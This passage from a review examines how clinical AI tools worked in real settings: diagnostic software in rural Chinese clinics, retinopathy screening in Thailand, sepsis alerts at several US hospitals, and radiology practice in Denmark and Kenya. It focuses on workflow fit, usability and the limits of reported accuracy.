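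The software mainly covered internal medicine. It had no codes for traditional Chinese medicine diagnoses and recommended no traditional Chinese remedies, although every clinic in the study had a department for traditional Chinese medicine. Nearly all the surgeons complained that the software handled problems such as wounds and fractures poorly. Half of the 22 participants therefore had a specialty that it covered badly or not at all, though they also saw general patients.

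The system took no account of income or insurance, and many of the patients had little money. Doctors stopped typing only to discuss treatment options. If a prescription triggers an insurer's alert, for instance about overuse of antibiotics, the insurer can refuse to pay, and the responsible clinician then has to cover the cost. Patients sometimes used another person's insurance card to get better coverage, so the record may contain someone else's history, which would make even the best model's output unreliable.

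Some of the problems were with usability rather than medicine. The system's window took up a third of the screen and could cover the "Save" and "Exit" buttons. Users had to scroll to find most features, and some didn't know certain features existed. Most users had received very little training. When the system posted many warnings at once, clinicians didn't read them all. It labelled some warnings "critically forbidden" and others "proceed with caution" without adequately explaining why.

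### Workarounds and valued uses

To get round these problems, clinicians minimised the window and kept handwritten lists of the medicines in stock, which they updated every week. If a doctor prescribed something that had run out, the pharmacy telephoned and the doctor changed the prescription and corrected the list. One doctor wore a name tag with a code that let patients reach him on WeChat, a messaging app, outside working hours. This gave patients time with him beyond a three-minute visit, but Wang and colleagues note that such conversations rarely get into the record, where decision support could use them.

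The handwritten lists show that some of the fixes would need little information. A doctor told the researchers that importing the pharmacy's data would make the system extremely useful and lead people to use it far more.

Despite their complaints, nearly all the clinicians were positive about the system. Wang and colleagues report that 18 of 20 thought it already supported their work, but do not explain why the total is not 22. They particularly liked the built-in search engine. The clinic computers were not connected to the internet, so doctors had previously looked up doses and side effects on their phones, in spreadsheets or on notes stuck to the wall, or had called the pharmacy. Clinicians also liked a feature that retrieved similar cases from leading hospitals, and one physician read these cases to educate himself even when he was not seeing a patient.

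Brilliant Doctor's reference material was not always right. It gave the dose of tamsulosin, a prostate medicine, as one pill a day. A surgeon followed this until some patients told him that two worked better, and he found that the printed instructions allowed one or two.

Clinicians valued the list of diagnoses for unfamiliar cases. Doctors in small clinics rarely see complicated illnesses and can mistake them for common ones, and several said the list reminded them of alternatives. They also appreciated warnings about dangerous drug combinations, which they used to track with hand-drawn tables on the wall. Doctors chose when to consult the software for most of these uses, while the unpopular functions required attention or data at every visit. In terms of task-technology fit, the product suited looking things up and thinking about rare cases, but not routine diagnosis.

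Many participants also used the list to check their own diagnosis, and felt more confident when the two agreed. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because in Type-In mode the software uses only what the doctor has chosen to write down. A doctor who already suspects gastritis is likely to record the symptoms that point to it, and the software may suggest gastritis for that reason alone. Disagreement is probably more informative, and participants said it led them to investigate further.

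The researchers did not interview patients or compare diagnoses with and without the system, so the study can't show whether any of this helped patients. The belief that the system prevents mistakes rests on the clinicians' impressions. The evidence about time and missing resources is stronger, because the researchers saw the crowded rooms and handwritten lists. Wang and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply elsewhere in rural China, let alone in other countries.

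### Eye screening in Thailand

The Thai programme had the narrower task of screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million diabetic patients but only 200 retinal specialists, half of whom practise in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work. The national screening programme began in 2013 and aimed to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients in each region.

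In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe how screening worked without AI. A nurse photographed the patient's retinas and looked at the images. Most nurses felt able to tell whether there was disease, but not how severe it was. They emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and usually got results one or two weeks later. Some sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually got an answer within days. An MIT Technology Review article from April 2020, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, puts the longest waits at ten weeks.

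Google's program was designed to analyse the photographs and recommend whether to refer the patient, in principle within ten minutes. The nurses could not make this judgement themselves and would otherwise have waited weeks for it, whereas Brilliant Doctor offered diagnoses to doctors who had usually made their own.

The nurses also hoped to improve their own reading of the images by comparing it with the program's, and to use the results as proof when doctors dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse told the researchers.

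Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months, observed the nurses at work and interviewed them. The clinics were in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The observation ran alongside a study of the program's accuracy, with patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision. The researchers worked for the company that made the program, but they reported the program's faults in some detail.

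### Rejected photographs and slow uploads

The program was trained on high-quality scans, and its designers had set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality to avoid unreliable results. Nurses in the clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the MIT Technology Review article reports that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. A 2026 review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, gives a range of 8% to 39%. That range may reflect differences between clinics, since Beede notes that lighting varied between them and affected image quality.

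At first, the study's rules sent every patient with an unreadable photograph to an ophthalmologist. These patients had to go to another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a photograph the program had rejected. Some spent time retaking or editing images, hoping the program would accept them.

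*AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020), a short commentary on the study, adds that patients also had to cope with the stress of a "positive" result that might be false. This evidence is indirect because the formal interviews were with nurses.

The program ran on remote computers, so nurses had to upload each photograph, and the connection in several clinics was slow. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. Patients liked getting instant results and complained when they didn't. A result that arrives during the visit is much more useful to a patient who has to travel home than one that comes later, so a slow connection removes part of the program's main advantage.

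During the study, the researchers changed the rule about unreadable photographs. An eye specialist reviewed each one alongside the patient's medical record and decided whether to refer the patient. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The change also brought back some of the specialist work that the program was meant to replace.

Okolo argues that the failures came from a poor understanding of how the clinics worked, and that the researchers should have used these methods before deployment. The criticism is only partly fair. As Okolo acknowledges, the team did fieldwork before and after it introduced the program. The observation also took place within a supervised study, and Beede and colleagues recommend such research because it can find problems before a tool is in wide use. Okolo also makes the broader point that nurses and patients should help shape a tool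 while developers can still change its design. This is harder to dispute, because a nurse could have told the developers about the lighting before they set the quality threshold.

### How the program could also be 94.7% accurate

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) published the accuracy results two years later in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. They analysed 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The program gave its recommendation in real time. As a safeguard, regional retina specialists also read every image, and the researchers compared both sets of readings with those of an expert panel.

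| Measure, for disease that threatens vision | Program | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The program missed fewer cases than the specialists did and raised about as many false alarms. This is consistent with the observations, because the accuracy figures cover only photographs the program accepted, and the nurses complained mostly about rejected photographs and slow uploads.

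A program can be accurate on the photographs it reads while many patients still get referrals they don't need. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have disease that threatens their sight, and the program can't read the photographs of 200. If disease is equally common among those 200, the other 800 include 80 people with the disease. At the sensitivity and specificity in the table, the program finds 73 of the 80 and wrongly flags 33 of the 720 without it, so it is right for about 95% of the 800. But if the clinic refers all 200 patients with unreadable photographs, 180 of them will make the journey without having the disease. In total, 213 people receive a referral they don't need, 180 of them because of an unreadable photograph.

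A more accurate model would reduce only the 33. The revised rule has a specialist look at rejected photographs first, which reduces the 180 without changing the measured accuracy. The example probably overstates the waste, since an unreadable photograph can be a sign of another eye problem, such as a cataract.

In the study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) received a referral. They included people with unreadable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with retinal disease, so the referral rate is a better guide to how much work the screening creates for eye doctors than the accuracy figure is.

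Many other studies have the same gap. The 2025 meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of eye-screening tools in poorer countries in which about 31 studies excluded ungradable images from their reported results. The International Centre for Eye Health's summary of research in these countries, *Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy in LMICs*, notes that only three of the reviewed studies examined whether a clinic could successfully implement such a tool.

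Researchers can also leave out whole sites. A later study of some of the same Thai patients, *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, tested whether a model could be used to decide who should return for screening first. It reports results both with and without a large rural site that had "practical implementation challenges". Reporting both is good practice, because the second set alone would omit the place where the tool had been hardest to use.

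### Did faster screening help patients?

Raumviboonsuk and colleagues did not measure whether patients kept their sight. In a comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) describe the supposed advantages, such as more patients following up on a referral they receive on the spot, as "implied but unproven". They also point out that the Thai programme's usual image graders are not retina specialists. A routine service in which those graders check the AI's results might therefore do less well than the study, in which retina specialists checked them.

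Later evidence supports part of the case for faster results. The 2025 meta-analysis found that AI screening increases the share of patients who attend a follow-up appointment. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye care provider as usual. The trial shows how much a wait and a second journey can reduce the share of patients who are examined. It also suggests that the Thai patients sent elsewhere because of a poor photograph were at risk of never being examined.

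### Which faults a stronger model would cure

Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate algorithm would have changed their findings. For most of the faults they found, that seems right.

| Fault | Would a stronger model cure it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful first diagnosis | Largely, if the record has enough information | Time or staff to take a history |
| Poor coverage of surgery and traditional medicine | Largely | Diagnosis codes for traditional medicine |
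| About 50 questions to answer | Partly | Nurses to ask them, or fewer questions |
| Rejected photographs | Partly | Better lighting, specialist review |
| Medicines out of stock or too expensive | No | Links to pharmacy and insurance data |
| Tests the clinic cannot do | No | Equipment, or advice on whom to refer |
| Slow uploads | No | A program that runs inside the clinic |
| Refills and referrals that fill the queue | No | A separate route for simple requests |

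The entries marked "partly" matter most for judging current tools, because both systems date from about 2019 and models have improved greatly since. Wang and colleagues suggested software that would listen to the consultation and fill in the record. Language models can now do this well, which removes much of the typing and might make Click-Through unnecessary. But doctors in Pinggu left out most of the history because they had no time to ask about it, so even a perfect transcript of a three-minute conversation would leave it out too. The crowded rooms and local dialects would also make transcription harder.

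With a current model, two or three well-chosen questions might also replace 50. They could fit into a short consultation if they came before the doctor had decided, for example while the patient was waiting. Neither study tested anything like this, though clinics in Kenya have since tried a language model in primary care.

A stronger model trained on images from ordinary clinics could probably read many of the Thai photographs that the old one rejected, but no model can recover the part of a retina hidden by a shadow. Like an alert threshold, the quality limit for photographs involves a trade-off. A stricter limit lets through fewer wrong answers but sends more healthy people on unnecessary journeys, so a clinic in Bangkok and one far from any specialist might reasonably choose different limits.

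Screening has also become faster. Google Research now says that patients in its screening partnerships receive a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. But patients found to have disease still need an eye doctor. Yuan and Lee warn that specialist care may not be available to the people a program identifies, and Retinal Physician cites a long-standing public health rule that treatment facilities should be in place before screening begins. With 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, a program that finds more disease could lengthen the wait for treatment unless it also frees specialists from reading normal photographs.

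## Interviews and observation on hospital wards that use risk alerts

The clinics in Pinggu and Thailand were short of equipment, nurses or fast connections. Large American hospitals have most of these, yet their staff often ignore risk alerts too. Researchers who interviewed and observed staff at several hospitals found possible reasons for this, as well as a few alerts that staff came to accept. Most of the tools they studied predict sepsis, which makes them easier to compare.

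### Why six clinicians ignored the Epic sepsis module

Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse at Ohio State University's medical centre, all of whom ignored the Epic module. The six had between four and 17 years of experience. The researchers, one of whom worked at the centre, began with their own contacts and asked them to suggest others. Each interview lasted about 35 minutes and started from a recent sepsis case, which tied the answers to a real event.

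False alarms were another reason, besides late alerts. An emergency physician said that doctors in the department already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour, and that extra false alarms became background noise. The paper gives a false positive rate of 87%, which probably means 87% of alerts were false. That would be close to the figure at Michigan.

The clinicians also couldn't tell why an obvious case of sepsis sometimes scored lower than a doubtful one. The module shows how much each factor contributes to a score, but this information is deep in the interface, and only one of the six knew about it. Another physician looked at the colour of the score and then followed the routine he had used for years. A more prominent explanation might not have helped much, because the record already shows more numbers than these clinicians can easily take in.

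Clinicians also could not tell from the score what to do. One emergency physician said that most of her colleagues ignored it because "it has not proved helpful to what we do next".

Zhang and colleagues attribute these complaints to a deeper fault in the module. They argue that physicians see it as a competitor because it predicts the final diagnosis, which is the physician's own job. This claim has less evidence than the other complaints and rests largely on one physician, who said that the module "tries to just make a decision" and that AI should not replace a doctor's decisions. The alerts were late and mostly false, which would be enough to explain why people ignored them. Users of another sepsis tool, TREWS, did not feel threatened by it, although it also flags patients as septic and asks the doctor to agree.

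### A redesign that suggests the next test

The researchers then built SepsisLab, a prototype meant to help with the earlier steps of diagnosis. A graph shows the patient's past risk as a solid line and the forecast as a dashed line, inside a grey band that represents uncertainty. The program also lists the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. A clinician can click on a test to see how its result might change the forecast before the test is done.

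To rank the tests, the program fills in the missing results with plausible random values many times and calculates the patient's risk each time. The standard deviation of those risks is the uncertainty, U. For each missing test i, the program draws 500 possible results, calculates the uncertainty that would remain after each, and takes the average, Uᵢ. The test with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, U − Uᵢ, ranks first.

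Suppose a patient has no lactate result and no white cell count, and the calculated risks have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If knowing the lactate would cut this to 6 points on average and knowing the white cell count would cut it to 12, the program recommends the lactate test.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive care records. The model's AUC was 0.79 with all laboratory results hidden, 0.89 when the program could request 9.6% of them, and 0.90 with all of them available. The researchers did not compare the program's choices with the same number of tests chosen by a doctor or at random, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed to the improvement.

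A test that makes the model more certain may also do little for the patient. The program asks for more tests when the entropy of the predicted risk p passes a set level:

e = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when the risk is 50%. But a physician who treats anyone above 20% benefits most from another test when the risk is close to 20%. At 50%, the risk is already well above that physician's threshold for starting antibiotics. Ranking tests by how likely they are to change the decision would fit the physician's task better.

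The same six clinicians then tried SepsisLab for about half an hour each, using the records of ten patients, five of whom had developed sepsis. All six liked the forecast and said they would use the test suggestions. The nurse thought a suggested test would be more useful in intensive care than the existing alert. One physician said of the suggested tests, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". His enthusiasm is encouraging for the designers but also suggests that a program could prompt unnecessary tests. Others worried about the model's reliability and about seeing too much information at once.

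These sessions are weak evidence that SepsisLab would work on a ward. The participants were reacting to a design based on their own complaints, its developers asked the questions, and nobody had other patients waiting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if a hospital installed the system in its EHR.

### The nurses who made the calls at Duke

Duke University Hospital tried to solve the same problems by changing who received the alert. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier pop-up warning fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. In 2016, a team led by Duke clinicians began work on a replacement, Sepsis Watch.

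The clinicians believed that most failures in sepsis treatment came from poor follow-up after somebody recognised the illness. American hospitals must report whether they complete a set of treatment steps, known as SEP-1, within hours of detecting sepsis. The team therefore designed much of the software to track those steps.

Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018. The model calculates each patient's risk every hour and shows it on an iPad as a coloured card. Emergency physicians do not see the iPad. A nurse from the rapid response team, who works elsewhere in the hospital, reads the patient's chart and calls the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks the treatment steps until they are complete. The nurse can't make the diagnosis or start treatment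 alone.

This arrangement reversed the usual chain of command. One nurse remembered thinking, "We are going to call ED attendings?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). The nurses and physicians often didn't know each other. Some physicians asked who was calling and whether they could face a malpractice suit if they decided not to treat.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the nurses made their calls acceptable to physicians. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call and avoided shift changes. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. Others mentioned the patient's cough or the antibiotics already given, to show that they had read the chart. One nurse said she didn't argue if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, because she was looking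 at a screen and the physician had seen the patient.

*Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, argues that a new AI system breaks existing relationships and routines, and that someone has to mend them before the system can function. Elish, an anthropologist who took part in the Duke research with separate funding, calls this "repair work". At Duke, nurses did most of it. They managed physicians' moods as well as conveying risk scores, and Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals and developers tend to overlook and undervalue this work. A hospital that bought the same model without paying for nurses' time would have only part of what Duke used.

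Repair does not always succeed. In an ethnographic study of an algorithm for acute kidney injury at two English hospitals, Bailey and colleagues (2020) found that coordinating the algorithm could hide the work of caring for patients. They describe the resulting organisation as oriented more towards the algorithm than towards people.

### What Duke's physicians thought of the calls

Sandhu interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months after the launch. The nurses were mostly positive. They found the application easy to use, trusted it more than earlier warning scores, and took pride in their new role, which one nurse preferred to the physical work of the ward.

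The physicians were less convinced. They agreed that a call got their attention faster than a pop-up and caused less alarm fatigue, but it still interrupted them, and they often learned nothing new from it. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a nurse would call an hour later to report that the patient had been flagged. Epic's first model similarly repeated what clinicians already suspected. Another physician had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. A physician who did get a call then had to find the patient's nurse and junior doctor to pass the message on.

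Several physicians thought the tool would be more useful in other departments, where staff think about sepsis less often. They may be right, though doctors don't always know what they miss. Some asked for feedback on sepsis cases that the model had flagged and they had missed, which would have tested their view.

Timing was a problem for both groups. The physicians wanted the call after they had examined the patient but before they had made the diagnosis or finished the treatment steps. The nurses felt uncomfortable calling about a patient with little in the record, so they sometimes waited for more results. Waiting made the calls more credible but used up some of the time gained by predicting early.

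At the threshold for a high-risk card, only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. At first, the nurses had to call about every patient who was high-risk or already met the sepsis criteria, so they improved the timing and wording of the alerts more than they reduced their number. After the interviews, Duke addressed the complaint about redundant calls by no longer requiring them for patients whose physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

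The team also made the graphs of each patient's risk over time less prominent. All six of Zhang's participants had praised a similar graph in SepsisLab. The users and designs differ, but a feature that clinicians like in a half-hour demonstration may matter less to them during a shift.

Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the project. Several of Sandhu's co-authors built Sepsis Watch, and four of the 15 participants had helped design it. Duke had also licensed the model to a company in July 2019. Elish was more independent, but she co-wrote the developers' paper. Over more than two years, the project's anthropologist conducted 27 interviews and over 30 hours of observation, so the account of the nurses' work doesn't depend on interviews alone.

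Hospital managers viewed the tool more favourably than physicians did. They told Elish and Watkins that it had greatly improved sepsis care, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021). Hao suggests that their views differed because managers saw the hospital's sepsis statistics, while physicians saw one emergency after another and did not all believe that Duke had a sepsis problem.

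### Why clinicians accepted TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, sends sepsis alerts directly to the nurses and physicians who treat the patient. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital. They worked in the emergency department, intensive care and general wards, and all had used the system for at least six months.

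None of the clinicians interviewed fully understood the TREWS model. Some wrongly thought it checked whether each measurement had crossed a fixed limit, as the hospital's previous alert did. The TREWS page marks the most important measurements with a star, but busy clinicians had little time to explore such features. They trusted the system because they had watched it work on many patients, or because a colleague or head of department had recommended it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled his own.

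This complicates the complaint about explanations at Ohio State. Clinicians may not need to know how an alert works if they find it reliable, but they want an explanation when alerts keep puzzling them. Zhang's participants asked for explanations of a score they already considered wrong most of the time.

TREWS also helped after the diagnosis. A physician could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived, and could then order treatment on the same page. Users described the system as a "second pair of eyes" that kept track of patients and prompted the next step. It helped them decide whom to see first in the emergency department. They did not feel it threatened their role, partly because, unlike the software, they could see and talk to the patient.

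After feedback from clinicians, the developers delayed each alert at the hospital until the patient's record showed a sign of organ dysfunction, which seems to contradict the purpose of early warning. Physicians wanted something they could verify at the bedside and tended to reject warnings about patients who looked well. When asked what would persuade them to act earlier, they mentioned evidence from clinical trials, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

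An alert can therefore come too early as well as too late. For example, a patient's record might first show a suspicious pattern at one o'clock, her blood pressure might fall at three, and her doctor might notice and order antibiotics at half past three. The doctor may not believe an alert at one and doesn't need one at four, so an alert is useful only between three and half past three. If the doctor is busy and would not have returned until six, an alert is useful for three hours. This may be why emergency physicians who are constantly looking for sepsis get less from an alert than staff who are watching many patients at once.

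Some users feared that colleagues would stop thinking for themselves. Others worried that regulators might use such systems to enforce standard treatment even when the doctor disagreed, which could lead to overtreatment.

The researchers had ties to the system they studied, so they were not neutral. Suchi Saria, who developed TREWS and co-wrote the study, is the founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, a medical AI company, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The interviewers were research assistants who knew the system. But Henry and colleagues report users' worries and misunderstandings, and warn that other hospitals may be less receptive.

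In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, Wardi, a developer of another sepsis tool, describes a different way to avoid redundant alerts. His team chose not to focus on patients who arrive with a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, because staff already recognise such cases. Leaving these patients out probably makes a model score lower on accuracy tests, since they are the easiest to get right.

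### Risk levels instead of percentages

The Austrian hospital that replaced its delirium percentages with three risk levels had a simpler way to handle the next step. Jauk and colleagues interviewed 15 clinicians there after more than seven months of use, for a study published in 2021. Parsons and colleagues report that the levels helped staff find patients who were near the boundary between two groups and needed extra care. Clinicians also found such tools helpful when they did not know the patient, such as on a night shift.

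Dividing a risk score into levels discards information. With boundaries at 30% and 60%, patients at 31% and 59% look the same, while patients at 29% and 31% look different. This matters little if the ward has only three possible responses, such as usual care, extra checks and a full prevention plan, and the boundaries match the risks at which staff would move from one to the next. If the boundaries are arbitrary, the colours only hide a percentage that clinicians could have judged for themselves.

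Sepsis Watch also replaced a continuous score with coloured categories, which the nurses liked. Neither hospital compared the two displays experimentally, so staff may have preferred the simpler version without making better decisions.

### Who should act on a slower disease

When a patient has sepsis, the person who has to act is usually in the hospital. It was less clear who should act when Duke introduced an algorithm for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that can lead to amputation. Family doctors, cardiologists, vascular surgeons and podiatrists may all treat the same patient, and each can assume that someone else is managing the disease. Many patients never receive statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs that guidelines recommend.

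*Development and Integration of Machine Learning Algorithm to Identify Peripheral Arterial Disease* (2023) reports 12 interviews from the first four weeks of use. The original plan was to give the results to cardiologists and vascular surgeons. Instead, a team of specialists, a pharmacist and others met by video for an hour each week, reviewed about 20 patients, and agreed on recommendations for around two-thirds of them. The team then sent each patient's primary care doctor a personal message through the EHR, with no pop-up. It prioritized patients with upcoming appointments so that doctors would get the message when they could use it.

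The arrangement suits a disease that develops over years, but it reaches few people. The algorithm flagged more than 1,000 patients a week, and the meeting discussed at most 2% of them, at about three minutes each. To reach more patients, the hospital would have to hold more meetings or let some recommendations go out without a full review, because a better algorithm would not increase the number the meeting could discuss.

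One clinician in the study said that she closed pop-ups without reading them, even though she wanted the help. A member of the technical team thought that small differences in model performance mattered far less than having a good physician to champion the project, but the interviews took place too early to show whether this was true. The 12 interviewees included everyone directly involved, but only two were clinical users, a vascular surgeon and a primary care provider. The study therefore provides much more evidence about how the team organised the messages than about how the doctors who received them responded.

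### Nurses' accounts from 2026

Nurses at Duke were trained on one new tool and had a say in how it worked, but *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes nurses who have to deal with many tools at once and have little say in any of them. Their November report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, draws on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources.

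The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose night shift is based on the experiences of real nurses. A scheduling system has assigned her a shift she had asked not to work, and she can't find anyone able to override it. While she is checking on one patient, an alert from a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to another patient who may fall. Later she corrects errors in AI-written chart summaries and orders. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

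Studies of a single tool miss this accumulation. If eight systems each interrupt a nurse three times in a 12-hour shift, each developer can reasonably call the burden light, but the nurse is interrupted 24 times, or once every half hour. The remote alert also moves the decision about which patient comes first away from the person at the bedside. Someone watching for falls may be right that the second patient is at risk, but cannot easily tell what will happen to the first if Susan leaves.

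Wells and Park examine a scheduling system, a patient-monitoring device and Epic's charting software in detail. They argue that hospitals are introducing such tools quickly and haphazardly, and often expect nurses to use them without saying who is responsible for an error. The report illustrates these problems with a composite character, so it can't show how common they are. Much of it concerns staffing and paperwork, where a tool may serve managers' goals even when it works as designed.

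Hospitals give more favourable accounts of their own systems. An article in Infection Control Today (2026) reports that at Goshen Health, an American health system, adherence to the SEP-1 treatment steps improved by 11% in the first 15 months of a new sepsis process. The average stay of patients with septic shock fell by nearly three days, with no associated increase in mortality. A comparison over time cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the other changes. The article says that much of the opportunity to improve sepsis care lies in connecting detection with prompt, coordinated action, and warns that too many low-value alerts would erode clinicians' trust. Nurses who criticise the alerts would probably agree with the hospital that a clear response is needed.

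### What separated accepted alerts from ignored ones

The three sepsis tools differed in several ways that users mentioned.

| | Epic module at Ohio State | Sepsis Watch at Duke | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who dealt with the alert first | Nurses and physicians treating the patient | A response-team nurse | Nurses and physicians treating the patient |
| When it arrived | Often after treatment had begun | Sometimes after the physician had ordered tests | After a sign of organ dysfunction |
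| Explanation | A list that few users found | None | Stars beside key measurements |
| What followed | A required acknowledgement | A conversation, then tracking of treatment | Confirmation or dismissal, then orders on the same page |
| Users' response | All six ignored it | Nurses positive, physicians mixed | Mostly positive |

The clearest common feature of Sepsis Watch and TREWS, the tools clinicians accepted, is that both helped clinicians carry out treatment after the alert. Both teams also changed their systems when users complained. The Epic module at Ohio State, which clinicians ignored, mainly gave them another message to answer. Neither explanations nor the choice of recipient distinguishes the accepted tools from the ignored one, since Sepsis Watch gave no explanations and TREWS, like the Epic module, alerted the treating staff directly.

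Epic's earlier reply to its critics, that other hospitals had used the same model with different workflows, fits this pattern. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, an academic critical care physician similarly argues that hospitals that regularly involve staff may learn where a warning could improve a team's response. If so, the six clinicians at Ohio State may have been judging their hospital's arrangements as much as Epic's model. But a different workflow would not make a late alert arrive sooner, and nurses would still have to spend time screening hundreds of false alarms.

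The interviews cannot show which of these differences mattered, because the hospitals changed many things at once and their models, patients and departments also differed. Staff may also have judged the new tools generously because earlier alerts had lowered their expectations. Every TREWS user compared it favourably with an older alert that kept flagging patients without sepsis, and Duke's staff remembered the pop-up they had cancelled 86% of the time.

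Interviews can also overrepresent clinicians who like an alert, because they may be more willing to take part. Suppose 60 of a hospital's 200 clinicians like an alert. If half of them agree to an interview but only a tenth of the other 140 do, the researchers will speak to 30 supporters and 14 critics. About 68% of participants will favour the alert, compared with 30% of all the clinicians. Recruiting more people in the same way would not correct this. Henry and colleagues selected participants from people who had used TREWS for at least six months and answered the invitation, so clinicians who had given up on it early were less likely to be included. At Duke, department leaders sent the invitations, which may have discouraged critics.

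The same caution applies to the negative study, because its six participants knew one another through professional contacts and may have shared a low opinion of the Epic module that was less common elsewhere in the hospital.

A hospital could test whether the nurse's call made the difference by using the same model on every ward and randomly assigning some wards to telephone calls and others to pop-ups. The interviews would still be useful for designing that experiment. For example, one physician at Duke described being more alert to sepsis while expecting a call, an effect that a count of accepted alerts would not measure.

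## Field studies in radiology departments

Radiologists spend much of the day reading images on a screen, so software that marks an image can reach them during the task it is meant to help with, whereas a sepsis alert interrupts staff who are busy with something else. That should make AI easier to fit into radiologists' work, and at some hospitals it has, but at others radiologists have mostly ignored similar tools.

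### From request to report

A chest X-ray starts with a referral, in which the treating doctor describes the patient's problem and asks a question, such as whether a cough is due to pneumonia. A radiographer takes the image and stores it in the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the software radiologists use to view images and write reports. The X-ray then goes onto a worklist. A radiologist selects it, interprets it with the help of the referral and any earlier images, and writes a report for the referring doctor.

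Radiologists can use AI at each step of reading and reporting an X-ray. A program can move X-rays that look urgent to the top of the worklist. It can mark suspicious areas, measure them or compare them with older images. It can also draft the report or check the radiologist's report for omissions. Errors have more serious consequences in some of these roles than in others. If a program wrongly moves a healthy patient up the list, the radiologist only reads that X-ray sooner than necessary, whereas a shadow wrongly marked as a tumour takes time to rule out.

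### Nine sites in Denmark and Kenya

For *Towards Clinically Useful AI* (2025), Zając, Andersen and colleagues observed radiology work at four sites in Denmark and five in Kenya, spending 67 hours with 18 radiologists and four radiographers between April 2021 and February 2023. Practice varied more by type of site than by country. The specialised hospital in Kenya handled chest X-rays more like its Danish counterpart than like a small general hospital in Kenya. The researchers had expected large differences between the countries because Denmark has one radiologist for every 12,000 people and Kenya has one for about every 265,000.

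Many sites had more X-rays than they could report in a day, and one Kenyan hospital had a backlog of 500. Radiologists also struggled to tell which X-ray to read next. The PACS at that hospital had a field for urgency, but staff marked every examination as urgent, so the radiologists ignored it. Elsewhere, radiologists relied on phone calls, but some clinics called only because they were about to close.

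Chest X-rays were hard to interpret because they flatten the chest into overlapping shadows, and one finding can hide behind another. An older image can help, since a spot unchanged for five years is unlikely to be cancer. One Danish radiologist called old X-rays "gold". But opening them one at a time was slow, and the medical record was in a separate system that busy radiologists rarely searched.

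Radiology reports also had to suit their readers. A radiologist in Kenya wrote reports for remote clinics where nurses and clinical officers treat patients without a doctor. If a report said "pneumonia", they would give a child antibiotics even if the child had no cough or fever, so the radiologist told them which symptoms to check before treating the child.

The table compares these difficulties with what the radiologists wanted from AI and what the products they had encountered could do.

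| Stage | What was hard | What radiologists wanted | What existing products offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Backlogs, and no easy view of what was urgent | Detection of emergencies, and sorting by the expertise needed | Nothing |
| Interpreting | Ambiguous shadows, and slow searches for old images and records | Help with subtle findings, measurements, comparison over time | Marks on findings, and processing of CT scans such as 3D models |
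| Reporting | Giving each reader the right information | A check for findings missing from the report | Nothing |

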